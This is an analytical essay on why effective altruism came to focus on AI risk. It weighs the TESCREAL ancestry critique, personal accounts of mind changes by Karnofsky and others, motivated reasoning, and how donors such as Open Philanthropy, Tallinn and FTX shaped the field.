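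The most direct evidence about effective altruism is a scoring system that Carla Zoe Cremer described in her Vox essay. The Centre for Effective Altruism had tested a measure of people's "potential expected long-term instrumental value", or PELTIV. People with an IQ below 120 lost points. People who worked on AI scored well, and people who worked on poverty or climate change scored badly. Gebru and Torres see the use of IQ as the eugenicists' obsession in a new form, but the scoring by cause is more relevant here. If staff used such scores to decide whom to invite or help, they could have filled the movement's leadership with people who already put AI first. Because the measure was a trial, it is weak evidence that this happened on any scale.

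Descent from eugenics could still help explain the focus on AI if effective altruists inherited the belief that intelligence is a single quantity and that whoever has the most of it will control the future. People who believe this will readily accept that a superintelligent machine could take over. A researcher could test this explanation by asking effective altruists what they believe about intelligence and comparing their answers with how they rate AI risk. Gebru and Torres instead rely on quotations from well-known people.

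### The same people

The movements share some leaders and donors. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were active Extropians in the 1990s, and Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. The investor Peter Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's institute and invested in DeepMind after its co-founder Demis Hassabis approached him around the institute's 2010 Singularity Summit. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

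To show that the communities as a whole overlap, Gebru and Torres would need to know what share of effective altruists are also transhumanists, and whether that share is higher than among similar people, such as other young graduates who work with computers. Instead, they name individuals. Early in the Truthdig essay, Torres defines a "TESCREAList" as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, but later as "anyone who's linked to more than one of these ideologies". The second definition is loose enough to include an effective altruist who cares about future generations but is horrified by the idea of becoming posthuman, so meeting it doesn't show that someone endorses most or all of the bundle.

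Links between organisations can be just as loose. Globaia's funding list includes $5.16 million from Open Philanthropy to Elon Musk's company xAI. According to the explanation underneath, the grant went to the Center for AI Safety, a separate organisation whose executive director advises xAI.

### What members believe

The third claim, about shared beliefs today, would explain the most about the movement's priorities if true. The best evidence on it comes from the EA Survey rather than from Gebru and Torres. The survey found only a moderate link between rating AI highly as a cause and believing that most future value will come from digital minds, which is a fairly transhumanist view.

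Sirius, a writer and longtime associate of the transhumanist movement, interviewed Torres for Mindplex Magazine mainly to find out how many people take the full set of TESCREAL ideas seriously, and planned to poll the magazine's readers. *Against Contractionism*, a reply to the interview also published in Mindplex, calls TESCREAL a lazy concept and compares it to the stereotype that all Scots are stingy.

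Gebru and Torres had partly anticipated this objection. They accept that many people working on AGI don't hold these views, but say that the ideologies drive the race anyway. Torres adds that the most influential figures often hold the most radical views. This answer is reasonable for a company, where a few founders and investors decide what to build and an engineer can work on it without sharing their hopes. It is less convincing for effective altruism, whose members choose their own careers and mostly their own donations. Bostrom's beliefs can't explain why a member who doesn't share them gives AI a high rating, unless that member is deferring to him.

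### Brennan's reply

Brennan thinks the term is useful for naming assumptions shared by people who disagree about AI. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying AI will cause deaths that AI could have prevented. Yet both assume that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI is one of the technologies that will most affect that future, and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who seem to disagree about everything but both want elections and free speech. Someone explaining American politics to a medieval peasant would need a name for those shared beliefs. People who talk mostly to each other may not notice that they share controversial assumptions, and outsiders may not know that the assumptions exist.

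However, people can take part in a conversation without believing every premise behind it. Brennan says it is not uncommon for an effective altruist to worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism or extropianism. Brennan gives no figures, but the argument for AI risk doesn't require either belief. Someone who expects to die at 85 and has no wish to visit another planet can still think that companies are about to build machines they can't control.

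Like Carey in 2015, Brennan replies that the case for AI work doesn't rest on tiny chances of saving trillions of digital minds. Torres also objects to Yudkowsky's view that torturing one person would be better than letting a vast number of people each get a speck of dust in the eye. Brennan replies that moral philosophy is full of repugnant thought experiments, and that Torres has found little evidence of anyone carrying these through to their conclusions.

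Brennan argues that the dispute with Torres is mainly about facts rather than longtermist philosophy, using the example of climate change, which Torres fears longtermists will neglect. Toby Ord puts the chance that climate change will cause human extinction at one in a thousand. For people who care only about the present, that risk might justify doing somewhat more than governments do now, while for longtermists it could justify a temporary ban on aeroplanes. Longtermists don't campaign for a ban because they think other dangers, including AI, are more likely to kill everyone. On Brennan's account, whether people worry more about AI or the climate depends on whether they think AI could drive us extinct within 30 years.

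This is mostly persuasive, though Brennan doesn't stick to it. By the end of the essay, Brennan describes the disagreement as "entirely and exclusively" about what utopia should look like, because Torres has called for slowing or halting technological innovation and Brennan thinks that would be disastrous for the poor and for disabled people. This is a different dispute from the factual one, which explains more about cause prioritisation. Torres's own position supports Brennan on the factual dispute. Torres rejects the whole bundle, yet has written that technology is far more likely to cause our extinction than to save us from it, and supports a moratorium on AI research. So, like Cremer and Kemp, Torres criticises the techno-utopians but still thinks advanced technology could be catastrophic.

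Ancestry still matters even if the dispute is factual. Nobody can measure the chance that AI will kill everyone, so people estimate it, and their estimates partly depend on the assumptions Brennan lists. Someone who has assumed since age 16 that machines will outthink us will probably give a higher estimate than someone who first heard the idea last year. The TESCREAL thesis is most plausible as an explanation of why effective altruists' estimates were so high in 2010 or 2015, when there was little AI progress to base them on. It explains less about people like Matthews, who thought the idea was silly and changed his mind after watching the technology improve.

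The term also has critics on the left. James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, wrote the essay *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. In Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times* (2025), they discussed what is wrong with the acronym and what could replace "bourgeois futurism". They reject the politics of Silicon Valley's elite but remain hopeful about technology, which complicates a critique that ties such hope to that elite.

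### People who want AI stopped and people who want it sooner

Andreessen's Twitter profile once described him as a "TESCREAList" and an AI accelerationist. The bundle therefore includes both people who want governments to ban the most advanced AI and people who want companies to build it as fast as they can. Torres thinks this supports the theory. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, quotes Torres as saying that effective altruists and "effective accelerationists" have "more or less identical" visions of the future.

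If that is right, the shared vision explains why both groups talk about AI so much, but not why effective altruists mostly sided with those worried about it, which made AI *risk* a leading cause.

People with the same hopes and values can disagree this sharply because they have different estimates of how much delaying AGI would reduce the risk. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that AGI would end disease and ageing, so that a ten-year delay would result in about 600 million deaths. If the delay reduces the chance that AI kills all 8 billion of us by one percentage point, it saves 80 million lives on average, and the accelerationists are right to object to it. If it reduces the chance by ten percentage points, it saves 800 million, and they are wrong to object.

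Values can make a difference too. Someone who also counts future generations would accept the delay in both cases, because extinction would mean the loss of far more than 8 billion lives. So longtermism makes people more cautious, while transhumanism alone may make them impatient. Grouping the two under one acronym hides the difference that matters most for explaining effective altruism.

Yudkowsky was a transhumanist both when he wanted to build advanced AI and when he wanted to stop it, so transhumanism can't explain why he changed his mind. It may well be why he was thinking about AI in the first place.

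### Effective altruism as a cult

Torres has since turned from the movement's ancestry to its behaviour, publishing a long essay called *Effective Altruism Is a Dangerous Cult* in December 2025. The following September, in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) described Anthropic as basically an effective altruist organisation and warned that its public share sale would bring the movement billions of dollars.

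The claim that effective altruism is a cult is a different explanation from the TESCREAL thesis. It holds that members believe what they do because the group controls what they hear and punishes doubt, wherever those beliefs came from. Cremer's account of the pressure over *Democratising Risk* is some evidence for this, but members argued about it publicly on the movement's own forum. They also disagree about causes more widely than a cult would normally want, and many have changed their own top priority.

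Much of the evidence in Torres's 2026 essay is about money and hypocrisy. MacAskill encouraged Bankman-Fried to earn money to give away, and Bankman-Fried is now serving 25 years in prison. Torres accuses MacAskill and others of spreading a false story about how modestly Bankman-Fried lived. The charity behind the Centre for Effective Altruism spent $18.5 million on a mansion in Oxfordshire, and most members learned of it only because Torres tweeted about it. MacAskill had a budget of up to $10 million to promote a book, according to a whistleblower at a publicity firm. These are reasons to be wary of the movement's leaders, but they don't explain its focus on AI risk, because leaders with the same faults could have run a movement devoted entirely to malaria.

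Other critics also compare the bundle to a religion, including some who would agree with Torres on little else. Sammons (2026), in *Meet TESCREAL, Silicon Valley's New Faith*, an article for a Catholic magazine, calls it a new religion that apes Catholicism. In *Is effective altruism really a doom cult?* (2026), the libertarian magazine Reason debated that question on a podcast. Mathur (2026), in *P(doom)*, a student newspaper article, uses the acronym to explain why an account linked to the US Department of War had announced that America would "NEVER be an effective altruist country". Brennan responds to the religious comparison by arguing that atheists have long looked for meaning in improving this world, and that if this makes a community a religion, religion is not a bad thing.

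In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, published in The New Republic, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced effective altruism because it justified their wealth. That may explain why rich people like the movement, but it doesn't explain why the movement focuses on AI risk. Paying for bed nets would justify a fortune at least as well, without suggesting that the donor's own industry might kill everyone.

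Torres now wants to turn the critique into policy. In *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, written just after the American midterm elections, Torres (2026) announces plans for an "anti-TESCREAL institute" and hopes that young progressives entering Congress will listen to it.

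## The view that the arguments persuaded people

Torres and the other critics trace the concern about AI to members' backgrounds, friends or inherited ideas. Many members say instead that they heard an argument, resisted it for a while, and eventually decided it was right.

### Following arguments to strange conclusions

On this account, effective altruism attracts people who will act on a conclusion even if it sounds odd. Olvera lists the questions members ask about any project, such as how many people it helps, whether someone else is already doing it, and whether it works when tested. These questions often lead to ideas that sound strange at first. Giving cash to poor people and campaigning for more housing both once seemed far-fetched. Olvera writes that AI safety "started with the same math".

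Ajeya Cotra, who researched AI risk for Open Philanthropy, described a similar tendency in *Critiquing Effective Altruism* (2022), an episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking. She said the movement keeps moving towards helping those whom markets can't serve. The global poor have little to spend, and animals and people who aren't born yet can't buy anything. If she is right, the same reasoning led members to both farm animals and AI, which would explain why the two causes rose together. Cotra discovered the movement at school through one of Peter Singer's books and soon became a fan of GiveWell. She didn't find it through LessWrong, though she then went to university in Berkeley, where rationalists are easy to meet.

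Selection matters in this explanation, as it did in Matthews's, but here the movement attracts people who follow arguments wherever they lead, rather than people with computing degrees. Such a group will reach some correct conclusions years before everyone else, but it will also accept some bad arguments that are hard to refute. Defenders of this view therefore need to show that members were responding to the quality of the case for focusing on AI risk. Their best evidence is that people changed their minds as the case improved.

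### Karnofsky's objections in 2012

The best-documented example is Holden Karnofsky, who wrote down his views before and after they changed. In 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell, he met people who told him about Yudkowsky's ideas. In a 2010 post on the GiveWell blog, he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. But he didn't think Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute was a good place to donate. Two years later, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he set out three objections to the institute's argument.

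The institute hoped to work out goals for a superhuman AI that would make it safe to let the AI reshape the world. Karnofsky put the chance that this would end in disaster above 90%, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the reasoning. He thought complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

He also thought the institute had ignored a safer kind of AI. An "agent" works out which action would best achieve its goal and then carries it out. A "tool" does the same calculation but only displays the result, as Google Maps does when it suggests a route. Google Maps has no goal that tricking the driver would serve. Practically all the software Karnofsky knew of worked as a tool or easily could, and he expected advanced AI to be similar. He had already argued the point with Jaan Tallinn, one of the institute's supporters,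 in an exchange that GiveWell (2011) published.

Finally, Karnofsky thought the institute's scenario was too specific. It assumed a sudden jump to AI that beats people at everything that matters. He thought specialised tools might change the world first and make any theory written in 2012 useless.

The rest of the post criticized the institute itself. Karnofsky wrote that it had few impressive endorsements or achievements, and that its supporters seemed to consider themselves unusually rational without much evidence. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget. He also rejected the argument that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation.

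The first of these objections gives little reason to worry less about AI. Karnofsky already believed that an all-powerful agent would very likely be catastrophic, however carefully people designed it. He felt reassured because he thought nobody needed to build one.

### What had changed by 2016

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, explained why he had come to consider AI risk an outstanding cause for donors. The table compares this account with his earlier objections.

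| Objection in 2012 | What he reported in 2016 | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can design safe goals without testing them | No direct answer, but history had made him more hopeful about work that nobody can test early on | Argument |
| AI can be a tool instead of an agent | New methods seemed to make agents easier to build, and he saw no AI researcher rely on the distinction | Event in AI, and argument |
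| The scenario is too specific | No direct answer, though he now expected transformative AI at a different date than before | Unclear |
| Few experts endorse the institute's views | One leading expert agreed about the problem, and others seemed uninterested without having concrete objections | Opinion of people |
| The institute is badly run | It had improved | Opinion of people |
| Supporters rely on tiny probabilities | Key staff argued for probabilities of at least 1% or 10% | Argument, and opinion of people |

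He said the most important change was in how he interpreted the experts' silence. In 2012 he assumed that any important subject has experts, and that if they ignored the institute, they probably had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to share. In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on AI. They gave him the impression that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject, or afraid of looking unserious, and didn't necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing it.

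Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out the next year. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand and would have expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it, since its message was much like the institute's. Instead, Stuart Russell agreed there was a problem, the published criticisms seemed weak, and friends told Karnofsky that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. After a conference in early 2015, he concluded that the strong counterarguments he had imagined didn't exist. No academic field was responsible for the question, so there were no experts in the sense he had meant.

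Defenders can fairly point out that Karnofsky gave up his theory when a prediction it implied failed. But the failed prediction was mostly evidence about people. The fact that nobody has a good objection to an argument doesn't show that the argument is sound, especially if few people have looked for one.

The timing also fits changing one's mind for the sake of status. Concern about AI risk had low status in 2012, but by 2015 famous people were endorsing it. Karnofsky considered whether he had earlier been avoiding low-status people and ideas. He wrote that it didn't feel that way, but that he didn't know of a good way to tell.

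Karnofsky's clearest reason based on AI itself was about the difference between tools and agents. Researchers were increasingly excited about deep learning and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Karnofsky came to think that reinforcement learning might make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool, and that people would struggle to see how such systems reached their decisions. Once he could no longer hope that AI would stay a tool, his own first objection became a reason to worry. An outsider can follow this reasoning without trusting anyone Karnofsky knew.

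### Trust as evidence for both sides

Karnofsky's opinion of the community had also changed. Before 2012 he had enjoyed its blogs but found some of its members hard to work with and likely to fail at fairly achievable goals. By 2016 he thought the best of them had investigated their subjects carefully, and he regarded effective altruists as the closest thing GiveWell had to a peer group. This made him more willing to believe their arguments about AI.

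Defenders can say that this is how sensible people learn: they find out who thinks carefully and give those people's views more weight. Karnofsky had also spent more time with conventionally successful people, and had expected further study to bring him closer to their views. Instead, it moved him further from them. He decided that these people were often too busy to have thought much about such questions.

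Critics see this as a first-hand account of peer influence. Karnofsky shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Bostrom's institute, and acknowledged that his changing social circle had played a relatively minor part. His changing opinions of the community and of AI risk also strengthened each other. He admired the community partly because it had noticed AI risk early, and that admiration was part of why he took AI risk more seriously. Until it is known whether the community was right about AI risk, this reasoning counts one piece of evidence twice. Karnofsky did have other evidence, such as Russell's agreement and the new methods in AI, but the double counting could have made him more confident than that evidence justified.

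Karnofsky has since acquired a personal stake. eNCA reports that he works for Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Anthropic didn't exist in 2016, so the job can't explain why he changed his mind. He described his reasons as "far from conclusive" and wrote that he wouldn't necessarily consider a reader unreasonable for holding Karnofsky's old view.

### Members who were first put off

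Many others have changed causes, including 42% of those who answered a question about it in the 2019 survey, but few have described the process as fully. Julia Wise, an early member who had devoted herself to global health, is an exception. In *Messy personal stuff that affected my cause prioritization* (Wise, 2022), she recalls learning about AI risk from LessWrong in 2011 and disliking the idea of spending money on it. She later recognised that she hadn't wanted competition for global health. She thought her annoyance at "AI people" should have warned her that group loyalty was affecting her thinking. After changing her mind, she kept donating to global health but began encouraging others to consider work on global catastrophes.

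Wise's post helped inspire the forecaster Eli Lifland to go through his own doubts in *Reasons I've been hesitant about high levels of near-ish AI* (2022). He had joined the movement because he was excited about saving lives, and it saddened him that AI safety might do far more good than anything else. He wanted children and found it hard to accept that AI might be the thing most likely to kill them young. He also enjoyed being a contrarian, but he decided that none of this should affect his estimate of the risk. He took other doubts more seriously, including that many smart people disagree and that stories about AI resemble religious ones.

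Lifland had been interested in machine learning before he heard of effective altruism, and found it a bit suspicious that the most important problem in the world was about machine learning. He stopped worrying when he caught himself making both objections Carey had complained about in 2015, one against AI experts and the other against everyone else. A commenter pointed out that both groups might be biased in the same direction, since AI is fun to think about, and Lifland added this to the post.

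These accounts are harder to explain by self-interest, since both writers had personal reasons to reject AI risk. But personal reasons may still have helped them accept it, because once people you respect have adopted a cause, agreeing with them is more comfortable than holding out.

### People who stayed unconvinced

If the case for focusing on AI risk is strong, people who study it should, on the whole, become more convinced by it, even if some do not. The evidence on whether this happens is patchy.

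Lukas Trötzmüller interviewed 22 effective altruists for *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* (2022). They either doubted that AI could plausibly cause extinction or thought the movement overrated the problem. Half had spent between 10 and 50 hours on the subject and 40% had spent at least 100, so most had looked into it and were still sceptical. Almost half used AI at least a little in their jobs. Trötzmüller had advertised for sceptics, so the interviews don't show how common they were. He found only a few of their arguments convincing.

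Some of the 22 interviewees gave sociological explanations. One called AI safety "the perfect mind virus for people in tech". Another suspected an echo chamber, because the arguments seemed to go back to a few admired thinkers such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky. But many gave reasons that later events could test. A translator had heard for decades that machines were about to replace translators, but still had to correct the machines' mistakes. Another person thought advanced AI was more than 50 years away, but would "definitely" want to invest a lot of effort if it were 20 years away. If the argument-based explanation is right, such people should have become more worried since 2022, and interviewing the same 22 again would be a good test.

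In *How I failed to form views on AI safety*, a Finnish data scientist describes reading *Superintelligence* and Russell's *Human Compatible*, taking a course on AI safety, and still having no clear opinion. At first she had told herself she didn't know enough, and later that she wasn't talented enough to work on the problem anyway. As she got more involved she grew anxious, because she liked effective altruism but the part about AI seemed weird. She eventually noticed that she was afraid of concluding that AI risk didn't matter. She also noticed that catastrophes seemed likely to her only in fields she knew nothing about.

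Her account supports both sides. She liked the movement, which gave her a reason to agree, but years of involvement didn't convince her. However, she thinks that if she had known at the start how seriously the movement's leaders took AI, she might have decided effective altruism wasn't for her. She would then have dropped out of the surveys before anyone could persuade her, and the remaining members would have looked slightly more united.

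People outside the movement have also struggled to form an opinion. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, the scientist Nielsen (2023) describes planning to spend a few weeks working one out and needing several months. In the talk *Will AI end everything?*, the speaker recalls arriving in America in 2008 and meeting a stranger who thought the speaker should work on AI risk instead. The speaker wasn't convinced but promised to think about it, and was still thinking about it years later.

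People who are persuaded by the arguments don't always act on them. Rice, in *Nobody understands what makes people snap into AI safety*, observes that plenty of rationalists believe in the cause and do nothing about it, and that something extra seems necessary before anyone drops other work. Friends, jobs and grants are obvious candidates.

### Progress in AI and support for the cause

If evidence persuaded effective altruists to focus on AI risk, support for that focus should have risen as AI improved, and people who changed their minds should cite reasons that an outsider could check.

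The years since 2022 fit this view well. AI improved quickly, and members' ratings for AI risk kept rising even though their agreement with longtermism slipped. Matthews and Coefficient's Alexander Berger both say that progress in AI changed their minds, and anyone can check that progress by comparing what AI systems could do in 2015 with what they can do now. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, early member henryaj recalls that the idea of a superintelligent machine taking over felt fanciful in 2015. Some people have become less worried, as one would expect if members think for themselves. *My AI vibes are shifting* describes how its writer's estimate of the chance of catastrophe fell from roughly 5% to 1% over a couple of years.

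The earlier evidence fits this view less well. In 2020 Garfinkel, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, wrote in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* that many people in the community, himself included, had become more sceptical of the classic arguments over the previous two or three years. He thought new criticisms were partly responsible. Yet members' ratings for AI rose during those years. If ordinary members had been following the arguments closely, one might expect such doubts to have slowed the rise.

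Defenders of this view can reply that newer arguments were replacing the classic ones, that AI was already improving, and that Garfinkel still considered AI a very big deal. These points may be enough to explain why specialists stayed concerned. But members who hadn't followed the debate can't have been responding to its details, and were probably relying on the specialists. The survey's analysts also describe a steady rise, whereas if members were responding to progress in AI itself, the rise would be expected to speed up after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The survey runs only every couple of years, so it is hard to tell whether it did.

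Progress in AI is also better evidence of when powerful AI will arrive than of whether people could control it. Someone may judge the timing by watching the technology, but accept the claim about control because the same people predicted both. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the commenter kyrah ai quotes Matthews as now trusting this community "much, much more", then suggests extending that trust to people who take the welfare of AI systems seriously, whose claims rest on separate evidence. It is reasonable to trust people who have been right before, but that trust can lead someone to accept claims that the original evidence doesn't support.

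### Whether people know what moved them

Critics can accept these accounts as honest and still doubt them, because people don't always know why they believe things. Insiders have made this point too. *The motivated reasoning critique of effective altruism* (Zhang, 2021) retells the story of a consultant who wrote an article estimating the value of a new medical device for the company developing it. Rereading the article about a decade later, the consultant saw that almost every choice had slightly favoured the device. Nobody had pressured the consultant, who had felt objective, and peer reviewers had missed the problem because each estimate was reasonable by itself.

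Zhang, who worked at Rethink Priorities, thought effective altruists were especially prone to motivated reasoning because they often have ideological reasons to want a particular answer and rarely find out whether they were right. Mistakes that lean towards the answer people want, rather than falling on both sides of the truth, suggest motivated reasoning, so Zhang looked for cases where someone had rechecked an organisation's claims. When Cotra followed up with people whose careers 80,000 Hours said it had changed, some gave it much less credit than it had claimed. An outside review also found a charity that prepares for global food disasters less cost-effective than the charity itself had. Zhang had gone looking for these few examples, and later agreed that the essay's theory was stronger than its evidence.

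The same test gives a mixed result for AI, since insiders have erred in both directions about its pace. Lifland mentions that Yudkowsky had sometimes expected new technology too soon, while Berger repeatedly expected too little progress. Nobody can yet test insiders' estimates of the danger this way.

*My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (Sempere, 2023) discusses which arguments about AI risk people hear. Sempere, a forecaster in the movement, put the chance of catastrophe at around 10% and thought that people who considered it almost certain had made a mistake. A small, clever community had spent years developing arguments for AI risk, and no comparable group had worked on the arguments against it. People who find the idea absurd usually work on something else rather than spend years refuting it.

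When one side has collected more arguments than the other, even a fair-minded listener can be misled. Suppose that advocates know ten good points in their favour, and that ten newcomers each arrive with a different objection. Each newcomer has one point against the advocate's ten and usually loses. Each might truthfully report that the arguments were persuasive, though none had heard the best case against. If the newcomers had pooled their objections first, it would have been ten against ten. One of Sempere's fellow forecasters compared this to Christian apologetics, where full-time defenders far outnumber full-time critics. The comparison doesn't show that the advocates are wrong, and the same forecaster noted that defenders of evolution had once built up similar resources against creationists.

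Sempere also noticed that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area often raise their estimates of the risk from AI. They may be learning from the best-informed people in the world, but separating people from their usual surroundings also makes them more receptive to many kinds of belief, true or false. Sempere quoted a co-founder who had left the Center for Applied Rationality as saying that its workshops had a partly hidden aim of "luring people into being scared about AI risk". This is one person's recollection in a Facebook thread, and Sempere did not think that other groups, such as 80,000 Hours, had erred as badly.

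The same doubts apply to people who reject AI risk, as Wise and Lifland found when they examined their own reluctance. People's tendency to misjudge their motives therefore doesn't favour either side unless there is some reason to think the pressure was stronger in one direction. Zhang suggests that such a reason might come from how donors choose whom to fund. Suppose politicians hold different opinions and never change them for money, and donors give anonymously to the candidates they already agree with. Nobody has been bribed, but voters will hear more from the candidates whom rich donors like. Similarly, every writer on AI risk could be sincere, and every reader could judge fairly, while donors affected which writers could afford to keep writing.

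## Whether the money came before the belief or after it

The first people to argue that AI was dangerous had very little money. They persuaded a few rich donors, whose grants then helped spread the argument to a much larger audience. The money came after these early advocates were convinced but before most effective altruists were, so the dates only partly fit the explanation that donors created the movement's concern about AI.

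### The first donors

Yudkowsky's institute was six years old when Peter Thiel, an investor and co-founder of PayPal, first gave it money in 2006. Thiel eventually gave more than $1.6 million, which was a lot for an organisation with a budget of less than $600,000 in 2009. The money helped Yudkowsky keep writing, but he already held his views. Thiel has since become a harsh critic of people who want to slow AI down, while Yudkowsky has come to want a worldwide ban, so the funding did not lead to conclusions that Thiel now supports.

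Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, met Yudkowsky in 2009 after reading his essays. By 2011 he was defending the institute's ideas to Karnofsky. He co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012 and the Future of Life Institute in 2014. Longterm Wiki's *Longtermist Funders* puts his lifetime giving to AI safety at more than $150 million.

Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* to his Twitter followers in August 2014, adding that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Five months later he gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million. Despite his fear of AI, he co-founded OpenAI at the end of 2015.

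All three men made their money in technology, and they paid people who were already making the argument. It therefore seems more likely that the argument persuaded them than that their money created the belief. But rich technologists also influenced which ideas got funded, because a thinker whose ideas appealed to them could hire staff. Someone with an equally good argument about another problem, such as soil erosion, may never have met a billionaire who liked it.

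### Moskovitz, Tuna and Bankman-Fried

The biggest donors took longer to reach AI. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna began giving in 2011 and at first mostly followed GiveWell's advice on health. Their work with GiveWell grew into Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky ran. Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015, while he was changing his mind for the mixture of reasons he later published. If the couple had wanted a cause that flattered the technology industry, they probably would not have spent four years on health first.

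Open Philanthropy did some of its most detailed thinking about AI after it had started funding work in the area. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes joining at the beginning of 2019, when the organisation was setting up a team to investigate the beliefs behind its choice of causes, especially those about AI, which someone summed up as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." By then Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million.

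Karnofsky had published a shorter case for focusing on AI risk in 2016, so the early grants had reasons behind them. But an organisation that has already committed itself will find it hard to discover that it was wrong, and these investigators worked for Open Philanthropy, whose beliefs they were checking. In a 2021 report, Carlsmith estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and later raised the estimate to more than 10%. A team hired just to justify the spending might have chosen a higher number, though 5% is easily enough to justify it.

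Sam Bankman-Fried joined the movement before he had a fortune, and the movement helped make him a donor. Torres dates Bankman-Fried's lunch with William MacAskill to 2012, when Bankman-Fried was a student who cared mostly about farm animals. He founded FTX in 2019. Its charitable arm, the FTX Future Fund, opened in February 2022 with AI among its main interests. The fund said it might give away as much as $1 billion that year, and by the summer it had committed about $130 million across all its causes.

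### The totals

In December 2021, two months before the Future Fund opened, Cremer and Kemp added up some of the funding in a footnote. By then, Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for potential risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemics, and over $37 million for other work on global catastrophic risks. About 59% of this money went to AI risks. Cremer and Kemp warned that not all of the AI grants concerned existential risk and that their list of donors was incomplete.

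| Donor | Cremer and Kemp, December 2021 | Other and later figures |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving | $196 million for AI | $168 million in 2024; $351 million in 2025; over $1 billion expected in 2026 |
| Jaan Tallinn | Co-founder of the Cambridge centre; no sum given | Over $150 million in his lifetime |
| Elon Musk | $10 million to the Future of Life Institute | Co-founded OpenAI in 2015 |
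| Vitalik Buterin, a cryptocurrency billionaire | Support for a $25 million AI safety programme at the same institute | A gift of cryptocurrency worth about $600 million on paper |
| Peter Thiel | Not listed | Over $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's institute |
| FTX Future Fund | Did not yet exist | About $130 million for all causes by mid-2022 |

The figure for Buterin's gift comes from *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a tally that members of the movement discuss and correct online. One contributor guessed that the institute could turn about half of the gift into usable money.

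If Coefficient spends what it expects to in 2026, it will give about five times as much for AI that year as Cremer and Kemp counted for all the years up to 2021. The comparison is rough because people define AI safety differently. For 2024, the *Overview* credits Coefficient with $63.6 million for AI safety, well under half of what Coefficient reports. The *Overview* also lists $13.2 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn mainly funds, and $4 million from the Long-Term Future Fund. Longterm Wiki estimates that Coefficient has supplied about 60% of the field's external funding.

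Yearly totals can mislead too. The *Overview* explains that Open Philanthropy often makes multi-year grants, such as $11 million over five years to Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley. The whole grant counts towards 2021, although the centre would spend only about $2 million of it a year.

The largest sums came after the 2024 EA Survey, so they can't explain AI's high ratings there. Only about 12% of what Open Philanthropy had given by the end of 2024 went to AI safety, so if members simply favored the best-funded causes, they would have stayed with malaria. However, a dollar spent on AI probably influences the movement more than a dollar spent on health. Grants for bed nets mostly buy nets for families who will never hear of effective altruism, while AI safety grants pay for fellowships, conferences and researchers, and some of the people they support fill in the survey.

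### Three ways money can shape belief

A donor can pay for conclusions by rewarding people who give the desired answer. To prove that this happened, a critic would need to find a researcher who lost a grant for reaching an unwelcome answer or changed a finding to keep one. Public examples are hard to find, and the Future Fund even offered prizes to people who could change its mind about AI. But researchers at an AI safety organisation can have an incentive to believe AI is dangerous without any pressure from a donor, because concluding that AI is safe would imply that their employer should probably close.

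There is much better evidence that donors choose whose views reach more people. Open Philanthropy paid $55 million to establish the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, and gave Bostrom's institute over $14 million. In November 2022 it gave $5.16 million to the Center for AI Safety, according to an earlier edition of the *Overview*. Six months later that group published a one-sentence warning about extinction, which hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed. The signatories presumably meant it, but writing the statement and collecting the signatures required staff.

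Once a field depends on a few donors, their influence can be hard to see. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that wants AI companies to rely on "meaningfully independent" testers. Bak-Coleman, who considers predictions of human extinction cranky, found the same people at several organisations. A board member of METR had also been a founding adviser at Transluce, another member organisation. The head of a third, Guidelight, had previously worked for OpenAI, the Georgetown think tank and Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors. Bak-Coleman argues that many of these organisations grew with effective altruist funding.

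A shared history doesn't show that the testers are lenient, and almost every experienced person in a young field will have worked for somebody relevant. But a reader who sees twelve names on a letter may assume that twelve separate groups with separate funding reached the same view.

The donors overlap as well. About half of the Long-Term Future Fund's money has come from Open Philanthropy. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* describes a new grant-maker, Lightcone Commons, whose initial money comes from Tallinn, Moskovitz, the Long-Term Future Fund and others. An applicant rejected by one of these funders can try another, which may judge the project differently, but much of the money comes from the same two fortunes.

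All this shows that money multiplied the number of people working on AI risk, but not that the donors backed them for bad reasons. A donor who had carefully studied the arguments and found them convincing would also have funded think tanks and fellowships. The arguments and the money may each have been necessary, in which case it makes little sense to ask which contributed more.

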